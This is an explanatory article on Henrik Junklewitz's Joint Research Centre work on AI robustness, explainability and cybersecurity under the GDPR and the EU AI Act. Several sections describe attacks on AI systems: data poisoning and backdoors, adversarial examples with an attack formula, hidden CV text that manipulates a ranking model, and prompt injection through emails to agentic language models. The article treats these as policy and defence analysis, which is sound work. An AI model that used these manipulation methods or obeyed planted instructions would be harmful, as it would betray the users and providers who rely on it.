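# Henrik Junklewitz on AI robustness, cybersecurity and AI Act standards at the EU Joint Research Centre

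## Henrik Junklewitz, the Joint Research Centre and the rules its reports address

Henrik Junklewitz is a physicist and machine-learning researcher who has worked at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. With colleagues there, he has written about AI systems' robustness (their ability to keep working properly despite errors, faults or unusual inputs) and their security against deliberate attack. He has also written about explainability, the degree to which someone can account for a system's output in terms a given audience understands.

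Much of this work concerns the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on AI. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its technical requirements are broad, and engineers need something more exact to build and test a product. The JRC reports deal largely with the gap between the two.

### From radio astronomy to machine learning

Junklewitz earned a diploma in physics in 2009 and a doctorate in 2014, both at the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich. He then did postdoctoral work in Bonn on statistical inference, machine learning and imaging for astrophysics, according to the biography in his interview with the European Science-Media Hub, *A scientist's opinion* (2021).

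In Munich, he researched how to make images from incomplete, noisy data. *RESOLVE* (Junklewitz, Bell and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm for radio interferometers, which are arrays of antennas that work together as one large telescope. Such an array measures the Fourier transform of the sky's brightness (its breakdown into waves of different lengths), but only at some points and always with noise, so infinitely many skies would fit the same data. The algorithm models the measurement as d = Rs + n, where d is the data, s the true sky, R the instrument's response and n the noise. It then uses Bayes' theorem to work out which skies are most probable, given the data and the prior assumptions that brightness is never negative, varies over many orders of magnitude, and is correlated between different points.

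RESOLVE produces an image and a map of its uncertainty. CLEAN, the standard method, gave no reliable estimate of that uncertainty. RESOLVE also did better than two established methods, one a variant of CLEAN, on simulated observations of extended sources. But it was slow, and *fastRESOLVE* (2016), which Junklewitz co-wrote, presented a faster successor.

By 2018 he was contributing to JRC reports. Some of his early papers there were on digital forensics. In 2020 and 2021 he and colleagues studied how to date a video from the traces left in it by small fluctuations in the electricity grid's frequency. The 2021 interview gives his title as scientific project officer for machine learning. The latest dated evidence of his affiliation is a journal article of 25 July 2025, which lists him at the JRC's site in Ispra, Italy.

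### The Joint Research Centre and the Commission

The JRC does research for the Commission's policy departments and has no power to make law. *Artificial Intelligence at the JRC* (Nativi, Anastasakis et al., 2020) records an internal workshop in July 2019 where staff presented machine learning for mapping settlements from satellite images, for checks under the EU's farm policy and for following the business cycle through the news. One session, "How can AI be fooled?", dealt with robustness and explainability in light of cybersecurity and data protection. Junklewitz co-wrote the proceedings with many others.

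The AI Act came from another part of the Commission, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). The European AI Office, which supports the Act's implementation, is part of DG CNECT, according to KAN's *European AI Office*. JRC researchers supply DG CNECT with technical analysis, and the two sometimes publish together. Two DG CNECT officials, Salvatore Scalzo and Gabriele Mazzini, co-wrote a 2023 paper on explainable AI with Junklewitz and other JRC staff. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief by Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, was another joint publication. Four of its seven authors were from the JRC, but Junklewitz was not among them.

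Authors who work this closely with the drafters of the AI Act are well placed to know what a provision was meant to do. But they are explaining a law that their own institution proposed, so they can't give an outsider's verdict on it.

JRC reports carry a disclaimer. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) includes a notice that its contents "do not necessarily reflect the position or opinion of the European Commission", and the 2020 workshop proceedings have an older wording to much the same effect. A statement in a JRC report about what the AI Act requires is therefore expert opinion, with no legal force. Readers also cannot assume that it is Junklewitz's personal view, because the reports are joint work and usually do not show who wrote a given passage or whether each author would defend it alone.

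His public record consists almost entirely of joint reports, papers and conference slides. His page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Henrik Junklewitz*, runs to May 2024 and lists no paper by him alone. There is no known solo essay or testimony by him on the risks of AI.

The 2021 interview, which is about art, comes nearest to giving Junklewitz's views on advanced AI. In it he says that real general AI is far off and that "artificial intelligence" can be a misnomer. He thinks it is more useful, and also "less dangerous", to regard AI as a powerful tool than as self-aware or capable of agency, because people then remember that its problems come from human factors such as bias in automated decisions. He describes current systems as working inside boundaries that humans have designed. The interview is weak evidence of what he thinks about advanced AI today, because he gave it fifteen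 months before the release of ChatGPT and his description fits a program built for one task much better than the general-purpose models that followed.

### How the high-risk rules work

The AI Act puts its heaviest technical duties on high-risk AI systems. Suppose a company sells a program that reads and ranks job applications. The program will normally count as high-risk, because recruitment is on the Act's list (Annex III) of uses that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The company is the program's "provider" and must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

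For this product, the requirements mean roughly that the company must look for foreseeable harms, such as the unfair rejection of older applicants, and reduce them throughout the product's life. It must check that its training data are suitable, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give employers usable instructions. A recruiter must be able to oversee the ranking and overrule it. Article 15, the part of the Act closest to Junklewitz's research, adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. All these requirements apply to the AI system, which is the whole product, including its databases and interfaces, and not just the trained model.

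Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements. A maker of recruitment software does this check itself. For some biometric systems, the provider may rely on its own check only if it has applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise, it has to bring in an outside body. Providers also need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for keeping their products compliant. In its 2024 brief, the Joint Research Centre gave August 2026 as the date from which the first high-risk systems would have to comply.

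Article 15 of the Act calls for an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity but sets no pass mark. An applicant might hide white text on a white background in a CV, worded to make the program rank that CV first. The provider clearly has to guard against such manipulation, but the Act does not specify which attacks to test, how many, or what failure rate is tolerable.

Harmonised standards are meant to supply such detail. They are European technical standards, written at the European Commission's request, that show how to meet a legal requirement. According to the Commission's published answers to common questions, the process begins with a standardisation request, the formal mandate to the European standards bodies. The Commission first adopted one for the AI Act in May 2023, addressed to CEN and CENELEC and covering ten areas, including robustness and cybersecurity. JTC 21, a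 joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend its meetings and may raise problems, but they do not write the text. The Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

That reference gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. If the company follows a cited standard on robustness, authorities must presume that its program meets the robustness requirement unless they prove otherwise. In its revised standardisation request, the European Commission limits the presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that are covered by the standard, or by the part of it that the provider has followed. A company that followed only the robustness standard would still have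 to show by other means that its data were sound.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. The company may instead design its own tests, or borrow them from the research literature, but it must then argue in its documentation that they satisfy Article 15. Adam Leon Smith, in *What happened*, calls this route more complex and more costly, so it mattered that the standards, due in August 2025, were delayed into 2026. ISO/IEC 42001, a widely known international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is not a substitute. Its goals differ from those of the quality management system in the Act, so the Commission asked for a new European standard.

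A system can also be high-risk because it serves as a safety component in a product such as a machine, toy, medical device or car. The boundaries of this second route are less settled. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025), on which Junklewitz is third author, examines them for self-driving cars. EU rules on machinery treat a safety component as something the machine could run without, such as an emergency stop. The software that detects pedestrians in a self-driving car is vital to safety, but the car cannot drive without it, so it would not count as a safety component under the machinery definition. The same is true of almost everything else that matters for safety in such a car.

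The AI Act's definition is wider and includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. The authors find it intuitive to count nearly all the driving software as such a component, but they want legislators to specify which systems qualify, because an ordinary car has more than 30,000 parts and a growing number of AI functions. Even for systems that qualify, the Act's requirements would apply to carmakers only through later acts under the EU's vehicle legislation.

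### Main publications on AI

The list below gives Junklewitz's position in the author order, which is only a rough guide to who did what. Ronan Hamon, a JRC colleague, co-wrote every item from 2020 onwards. Junklewitz also contributed to the JRC's general report on cybersecurity, *Cybersecurity, Our Digital Anchor* (2020).

- 2018: *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*, a broad JRC survey of the technology and its effects on society. One of about twenty authors, in alphabetical order.
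- 2020: *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, a JRC technical report. Second of three.
- 2021: *Impossible Explanations?*, a conference paper on explaining automated decisions under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Second of six.
- 2021: Dede, Hamon and colleagues, *Cybersecurity challenges in the uptake of artificial intelligence in autonomous driving*, written with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Third of six.
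- 2022: *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Explainability in the GDPR*, a journal article. Second of five.
- 2023: *AI Watch: Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update*, a comparison of existing standards with the proposed AI Act. Seventh of ten, in the order given by EconPapers' *JRC Research Reports*.
- 2023: *Analysis of the Preliminary AI Standardisation Work Plan in Support of the AI Act*. Fourth of eight.
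- 2023: the report by Kriston and colleagues on automated vehicles, which came out of a workshop in March 2022. Fourth of six.
- 2023: *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act*, the conference paper with the two DG CNECT officials. Sixth of eleven.
- 2023: *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a JRC report that sets out guiding principles. First of six.
- 2023: *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a conference paper on attacks that alter real objects in order to mislead a model. Second of two.
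- 2025: the article by Fernández Llorca and colleagues on testing self-driving cars. Third of twelve.

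## Robustness and explainability: the 2020 report and the papers on data protection law

In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020) argued that AI needed its own certificates and technical standards, fifteen months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Their report covers only machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. The program finds correlations that may not reflect causes, so it can fail on inputs unlike its examples, and its makers often cannot say why it produced a given output.

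AI systems can fail without being attacked. Before a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car's software classified a pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown static object, and 2.5 seconds before impact as a bicycle. The design did not account for jaywalkers. The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision.

### Attacks on models and the defences against them

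In data poisoning, an attacker puts false data into the training set to weaken the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. Systems that retrain constantly on new data are especially exposed, because the attacker can feed in harmless-looking items that gradually shift the line between categories. Companies also reuse models trained by others, which may already contain a backdoor.

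The main defence the report proposes is to clean the data, using handwritten rules or another AI system as a filter, with human checks in the most important cases. A filter that checks items one at a time will struggle to detect gradual changes in the data when each item is harmless on its own. Cleaning one's own data also doesn't protect against a backdoor in a model bought from someone else.

Attackers use adversarial examples against models that have finished training. Given a picture x, the attacker looks for a change δ, too small for a person to notice, that makes the model label x + δ wrongly. One technique, the Basic Iterative Method, repeats the step x_new = x + α · sign(∇L), where L is the model's error, ∇L is how that error responds to each pixel, and α is a small step size. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and a cap on the total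 change keeps the picture looking the same. Hamon and colleagues show a picture of a school bus that a standard image classifier recognises. After this method alters the picture, the classifier gives a wrong label with high confidence.

Keeping the model secret offers little protection. An attacker can send it queries, train a substitute on its outputs and use the substitute to craft the altered pictures, which often fool the original model too.

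The report's remaining category, "model flaws", covers weaknesses in the mathematics of learning, such as an architecture that reacts badly to noise. It is the vaguest of the three. It overlaps with adversarial examples, and the authors describe no separate attack under it.

Developers can harden a model by training it on known adversarial examples, though this usually reduces its performance. In another defence, distillation, they train one network on the probabilities that another produces instead of on plain labels, which should make it less sensitive to small changes in its input. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke this defence, and its inventors revised it to resist the new attacks. Hamon and colleagues expected this cycle of attack and defence to continue, as it has for decades in ordinary computer security. If they are right, passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks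 the testers knew about.

Formal verification could give stronger guarantees, because it uses mathematical proof. Ideally, researchers would prove that a malware detector never labels a malicious file as harmless, but nobody can list all malicious files, and no exact definition of one exists. They settle for proving that the output stays the same for every input within a small distance of a known example. Efficient algorithms can do this for linear operations, but neural networks are highly non-linear, so the methods have to approximate. The authors found that these methods did not yet scale to large networks.

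That was a fair account of the methods they surveyed, but it leaves out randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues had already applied to a large image classifier in 2019. The technique adds random noise to many copies of an input and uses the classifier's most common prediction. It scales well, but its guarantee is statistical and, like those of the other methods, covers only small changes to a given input.

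### The recommendations and the AI Act

The report makes four recommendations:

- Organisations should assess an AI system's effects on people, following the model of the data protection impact assessment in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).
- Standard tests should establish how robust a model is, and for what kinds of input.
- Engineers should have published guidance on known vulnerabilities and fixes, since many of them come from statistics and know little about computer security.
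- Developers of systems that could harm fundamental rights should plan from the start how to explain the outputs, which the authors call explainability-by-design.

All four have counterparts in the final AI Act, although this does not show that the report led to them. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones, including banks that score borrowers, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. This is narrower than the 2020 proposal, which covered any automated system that could harm people's interests, including machines moving through public space. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for robustness, and its cybersecurity paragraph lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, but it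 does not cover the people affected by that output, who must rely on other parts of the Act.

Hamon and colleagues also asked whether a certificate should expire. A system that keeps learning may, after a few updates, behave very differently from the version that passed the test. Under the Act, certificates from outside assessors last at most five years, or four for uses on the Annex III list. A substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment do not count. Most providers of Annex III systems check their own products, so they have no certificate to expire. Whether they must assess a system again depends on what counts as a substantial modification.

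The report's claim that AI researchers agreed human-level intelligence was unlikely to emerge "in the coming decades" has aged badly. The report cited no source for this agreement, which was doubtful even in 2020. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years.

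By November 2026, prominent forecasts were far shorter. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of a minimal form of human-level AI before 2028 at over 50%. The same passage of the 2020 report also states that an autonomous system without safeguards to monitor it may do harm whatever its specifications, a point that does not depend on forecast dates.

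### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions have applied since 2018. Junklewitz and JRC colleagues wrote two papers with legal scholars on whether complex models can satisfy those rules. *Impossible Explanations?* (2021) works through a COVID-19 diagnosis, and *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Explainability in the GDPR* (2022) adds a case about credit.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also require the organisation to provide "meaningful information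 about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

None of these articles expressly grants a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in recital 71, part of its preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. Authors therefore disagree about how firm the right is. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) finds that a narrow right "potentially exists" within Article 22(3), while *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of guidelines for medical imaging, treats the right to an explanation as legally binding.

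The 2022 article draws on an interpretation in which riskier decisions may call for more specific explanations. For a low-risk decision, a general account of how the system works may be enough. A medium-risk decision may call for an explanation of how the system treats a particular group of cases, and a high-risk decision may call for reasons specific to the individual. The article also relies on guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, which says that people can contest a decision only if they fully understand how it was made and on what basis.

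### A refused loan

When a bank's system decides who gets a loan, the stakes are high, so the bank must give applicants general information about the system beforehand and, on the authors' reading, reasons for each particular refusal afterwards. An applicant who is refused can also demand a review by a person with the power to change the decision.

The data here are a table with named columns, such as employment and location. A simple model like logistic regression multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default. The weights show directly how much each entry raised or lowered the result. For more opaque models, a popular technique called SHAP takes the difference between this applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the entries, using a method from game theory.

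A list of contributions may still not mean much to the applicant. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts explanations of a credit decision. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information.

A counterfactual explanation is easier to follow because it states what would have had to be different to change the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, sets three aims for such explanations: to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result next time.

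An invented example in the 2020 report shows that an explanation can achieve some of these aims and miss others. A university's system allocates scholarships from the previous year's marks and also considers the academic standard of the applicant's class. It refuses student A and lists three conditions, any one of which would have been enough:

- an overall average above 14, where the student has 12.6;
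- a mathematics mark above 11, where the student has 12, together with a class average in physics below 11, where the class has 13;
- a physics mark above the class average, where the student has 11 and the class 12.6.

(The example gives two different class averages in physics, 13 and 12.6, apparently by mistake.)

Anyone can understand this explanation, but the student can do little with it. The marks are from last year. In the condition that combines mathematics and physics, the student already meets the mathematics part, so the outcome depends entirely on classmates having done worse in physics. The student could aim for a higher overall average next year but can't control classmates' marks. The explanation is still useful for a challenge because it shows that the university penalises applicants for having strong classmates, which the student can argue is unfair.

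### A chest X-ray in an emergency ward

In the medical case, a patient with COVID-19 symptoms arrives at a hospital during a severe outbreak. Blood tests suggest an infection, but no doctor will be free for hours. The patient may let an automated system, exceptionally authorised for this use, decide from a chest X-ray whether the illness is probably COVID-19. Article 22 applies because the result affects access to treatment and the need to isolate. The hospital must give the patient a general explanation beforehand and, because the risks are high, may also have to explain the individual result.

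The authors built such a system with ResNet-50, a deep neural network for images. It classified 99% of previously unseen cases correctly but detected only 85% of the COVID-19 cases. Both figures can be true only if infected patients made up at most about 7% of the test set, since missing 15% of a larger group would push the error rate above 1%. The patient in the scenario is much more likely than that to be infected, so the 15% of infections the system misses matter more here than its overall accuracy.

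The usual explanation for an image is a heat map of the regions that most influenced the result. It leaves out the essential part for the patient, which is how those regions affected the result. *FUTURE-AI* notes that similar maps can highlight the infected area of a lung without showing how that area affects the decision. A counterfactual explanation is also possible, but a patient can't interpret a change to thousands of pixels the way an applicant can interpret a missed mark.

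*Bridging the Gap Between AI and Explainability in the GDPR* argues that a generally legible explanation "may be simply impossible" when a neural network makes a diagnosis from an X-ray. An X-ray consists of thousands of pixels, none of which means anything alone, and the network combines them in ways that have no everyday names. It may also use faint patterns that people cannot detect. Current explanation techniques cannot establish a causal link between the image and the diagnosis, and they are themselves hard to understand. A patient who is ill and has no technical training might not understand even a good explanation.

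The argument is weakest where it moves from "no complete explanation" to "no adequate explanation". Doctors cannot fully explain how they perceive an X-ray either, but a patient can learn something useful from hearing which signs the doctor saw. The authors partly recognise this, since they note that Articles 13 to 15 do not explicitly require a full explanation of the system.

If the law did require an explanation, they think it would leave an unattractive choice between banning advanced systems and tolerating systems that break the rules. They propose treating explanation as one safeguard among several instead. The hospital could apply the others without seeing inside the model. It would carry out a data protection impact assessment and publish at least part of it, check the training data for bias, monitor whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, and send cases with a high risk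 of error to a human.

Trustworthiness-by-design extends the idea to the development of the system. Developers would build in robustness, fairness and security along with explainability, and assess them together. Strong performance might then justify making a system less legible if that performance could save lives, and an expert auditor might learn enough about the system from thorough testing, even if a patient cannot understand it.

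Much depends on how good that testing is. Physics World reported an audit of COVID-19 X-ray models in which researchers swapped the written text between images of infected and uninfected patients and found that the models' performance depended partly on that text. Such a model can do well in tests and fail at a new hospital that labels its images differently. The audit supports the authors' call for more thorough checks, but it also shows that measuring high accuracy is not enough without knowing what a model relies on.

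These safeguards also protect patients as a group better than they protect any one patient. An audit may show that the system is fair on average, but a patient who wants to contest a diagnosis needs to know what might be wrong with that diagnosis. Human review gives the patient some protection, provided the doctor examines the X-ray afresh and does not simply approve the output.

### Interpretable models, the Court's ruling and Article 86

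Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose work the 2020 report cites, argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. The evidence in credit scoring supports her view. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) tested interpretable models on loans from the Lending Club platform and found that they performed about as well as an opaque benchmark with only 10 features, 88.5% fewer than the full set.

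Interpretable models also avoid a problem with explanations added to an opaque model afterwards. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that a bank and a rejected applicant have opposing interests. Different techniques can give different explanations of the same decision, so the bank can choose the one that suits it. Rudin's case is harder to make for X-rays, which have no short list of meaningful variables to start from. The claim of impossibility therefore has some force for imaging but little for credit.

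In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice settled part of the legal question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain to the customer the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. It could be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. Where a company invokes trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

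The ruling makes the duty easier to meet than the authors feared, because it requires an explanation an ordinary person can use, not a full account of the model. The Court also said that a system's complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining, so impact assessments and audits can add to an explanation but cannot replace it. However, the case concerned credit, and the Court did not say what would count as an intelligible account of a decision based on thousands of pixels.

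Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of AI. It applies only to uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

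Credit scoring is on that list. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, which places it outside Article 86, but the list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The patient in the scenario might therefore have the right if the hospital used the result to decide whom to admit first. Even then, the wording could be read as letting the hospital explain how staff used the result and what else they considered, without explaining how the network produced the result from the X-ray.

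## Cybersecurity under the AI Act: the 2023 guiding principles

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a JRC report with Junklewitz as first author, examines the part of Article 15 on protecting AI systems from tampering. It offers four guiding principles for securing high-risk AI systems and concludes that some of these systems may be unable to comply with the law. The report appeared in September 2023, three months before EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act, and analyses the Commission's 2021 proposal.

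### What Article 15 requires

High-risk AI systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider's protective measures must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, address attacks specific to AI. The 2021 proposal named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. The final text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, adds model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a ready-made component used in training. It also adds confidentiality attacks, which extract secrets from a model, such as personal data from its training set.

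The proposal would have required providers to prevent and control such attacks. The final text also requires them, where appropriate, to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, so protection has to continue after the product goes on sale.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. No authority or court has therefore had occasion to test the JRC's principles against a real product.

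### The reasoning behind the principles

A model needs other software to check a password, receive a photograph or display a result. Since the proposal regulates AI systems, Junklewitz and colleagues conclude that its cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole system and not directly to its parts. A provider may then use a model with known weaknesses, as long as the rest of the product keeps attackers from exploiting them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal gives this reading some support in a recital under which providers should consider the underlying computer infrastructure as well as the training data and the model. The final recital, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds "security controls" as an example of a suitable measure. The same reasoning can count against a provider with a robust model, because the system is still insecure if an attacker can edit its database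 of results.

The authors also hold that compliance requires a security risk assessment. This is separate from the Act's own risk classification, which depends on what a system is for and does not show how an attacker might get in. Two recruitment programs in the same legal class may need different protection. The provider has to look at the design, work out which components an attacker could reach and with what effect, and choose measures accordingly.

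Those measures should combine proven cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI. Passwords, encryption, activity logs and prompt software updates protect an AI product much as they protect any other. But a firewall will let through a picture with adversarially altered pixels because the file is valid, and training a model on adversarial examples doesn't protect against a stolen password. The authors therefore recommend security-in-depth, meaning several layers of protection, and want providers to maintain it throughout the product's life.

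The remaining principle is that the state of the art for securing AI models has limits. The 2020 report had described how attackers broke one defence after another. If developers cannot fix a weakness inside the model, they must contain it elsewhere in the system, so this principle depends heavily on the claim that the law applies to the system as a whole.

### One model in two settings

The JRC report gives the example of a locally run tool used by trained staff. Suppose the tool helps officials at a benefits office judge whether claimants qualify, which is a high-risk use under Annex III, and the officials type in all the data themselves.

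Article 15 covers the whole tool, including the login, the claims database and the screens that officials see. According to the risk assessment, an attacker would have to break into the office network, recruit an official or corrupt the training data in advance. The office can address much of this risk with ordinary controls, such as restricting access, keeping the tool off the internet and logging who entered what. The AI-specific work is mainly checking the training data and the model's origin, because login controls would not stop a backdoor built into the model. Even if the model is easy to fool in a laboratory, it could be acceptable here, because hardly anyone is in a position to attack it and an official can investigate an odd result.

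If the same model were behind a public website where claimants enter their own data, upload documents and receive an immediate answer, a variant the JRC report does not discuss, its legal classification would stay the same but the risk assessment would change almost completely. Anyone could send the model an input, see the result and try again. A login would still protect the database, but it could not keep attackers away from the model when the attackers are ordinary users. The provider would need limits on repeated queries, filters for suspicious documents and checks against independent records, and these would have to work well enough to compensate for the model's errors.

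Repeated attempts can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attack must pass three layers, each of which independently stops 90% of attacks. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real attackers may do better, because they learn from each refusal, and an input designed to fool the model may also fool an AI filter placed in front of it.

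Running the tool locally does not guarantee safety either. If the officials feed it scanned letters from claimants, outsiders can get text into the model by post. This is the same weakness that the hidden white text in a CV exploits, and training staff on passwords will not remove it.

### When outer layers cannot make up for a weak model

The report's strongest conclusion is that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies may be unable to meet the cybersecurity requirement unless developers introduce new controls. That condition appears in the closing passage but not in the abstract. It limits the claim to what existing techniques can do, so the report does not permanently rule out any technology. The warning is still serious because a provider may not lawfully sell a high-risk system that fails the requirement. Laura Jugel writes in *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, slides from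 the European AI Office, that a high-risk system that is not cybersecure is "by definition, not safe" under the Act.

An "appropriate" level of cybersecurity can be read in two ways. On a lenient reading, a provider who uses the best available protection has done enough, however weak it is. A recital in the 2021 proposal gives this reading some support by tying the required level to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". On a strict reading, protection must match the risk, and a system that cannot be protected well enough must stay off the market. The JRC's conclusion makes sense only on the strict reading, which also fits Article 15 better because the article ties security measures to the risks. On the lenient reading, the weakest requirements would oddly apply to the technologies that are hardest to secure.

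Outer layers can compensate for a weak model if they keep attackers away from it or catch its mistakes before they cause harm. At the benefits office, an official can compare a claimant's stated income with tax records, which stay the same even if an attacker fools the model.

Face recognition in a crowded station is a much harder case. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues showed that a person wearing specially printed spectacle frames could evade a face-recognition model or pass for someone else. A station cannot use a login to control who appears on its cameras. The AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which protects a passer-by whom the system mistakes for a suspect. The requirement does not help when a wanted person wears the frames and the system finds no match, because there is nothing to confirm. To catch such misses, staff would have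 to check every face themselves.

Language models that read documents and take actions raise a similar problem. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. A company can limit the damage by denying the model access to payments or requiring a person to approve each one. Both controls are sound, but they remove some of the autonomy that made the product attractive, and a person who approves hundreds of actions a day will stop reading them. Research in 2025 and 2026 has produced better defences, but none that makes large models reliably resistant to a determined attacker.

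### How an assessor would check

Junklewitz presented slides on AI cybersecurity for the EU agency ENISA in 2023. In *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations*, Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues (2024) identify three challenges to compliance: the diversity and complexity of AI technologies, assessing risks specific to AI, and developing systems that are secure by design.

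An assessor can look up an ordinary program's known vulnerabilities in a public catalogue and check whether the maker has installed the patches. Adversarial weaknesses in an AI model are harder to check and fix because they usually come from what the model learned rather than from a faulty line of code, and retraining to remove one weakness may create another. A method for testing an image classifier may also be of no use for a language model.

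The article finds gaps in current approaches to security conformity assessment and no established practices tailored to AI. This makes the 2023 advice harder to follow, because providers can draw on decades of experience for conventional controls but have little for AI-specific ones. The article calls for further research and for "continuous alignment" between what the law demands and what the technology can do, and it leaves open the possibility that the two will not align.

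### Duties on general-purpose models

Unlike the 2021 proposal, the final Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build into many different products. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This cybersecurity duty has applied since August 2025.

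The JRC's statement that the cybersecurity requirement falls on systems therefore remains correct for Article 15 but no longer describes the Act as a whole. The two articles also cover partly different dangers. Article 15 is mainly about someone manipulating a product, while the recital that accompanies Article 55 also covers losing control of the model. Casarosa (2024), in *The risk of unreliable standards*, notes that the recital lists accidental leaks, unsanctioned releases and theft.

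Security-in-depth is of limited use once a model has been stolen. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Layers of protection can stop a thief from copying them. But the filters, query limits and human checks that made the model safe to use are part of the surrounding system, so a thief can run the copy without them.

A company that builds recruitment software on a powerful general-purpose model still has to meet Article 15 for its own product. Even if the model's developer has protected the weights perfectly, hidden text in a CV may still manipulate the software. To assess that risk, the company needs information that only the developer has. The AI Act, as amended in 2026, requires the company and the developer to agree in writing on the necessary information, technical access and assistance. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from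 this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

Many high-risk AI systems will also come under the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets cybersecurity rules for hardware and software products. To avoid duplicate work, Article 12 of that law treats a system that meets the law's requirements as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The provider must still show that the system is accurate and robust. The Commission had already included this link in Article 8 of its 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, a year before the JRC report appeared.

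The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the Cyber Resilience Act as giving technical content to the AI Act's open-ended term "cybersecurity". The manufacturer's declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the product meets the law, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77*, the risk assessment behind that declaration should consider data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Encrypting a database and fixing ordinary software bugs is therefore not enough if the manufacturer ignores risks to the model.

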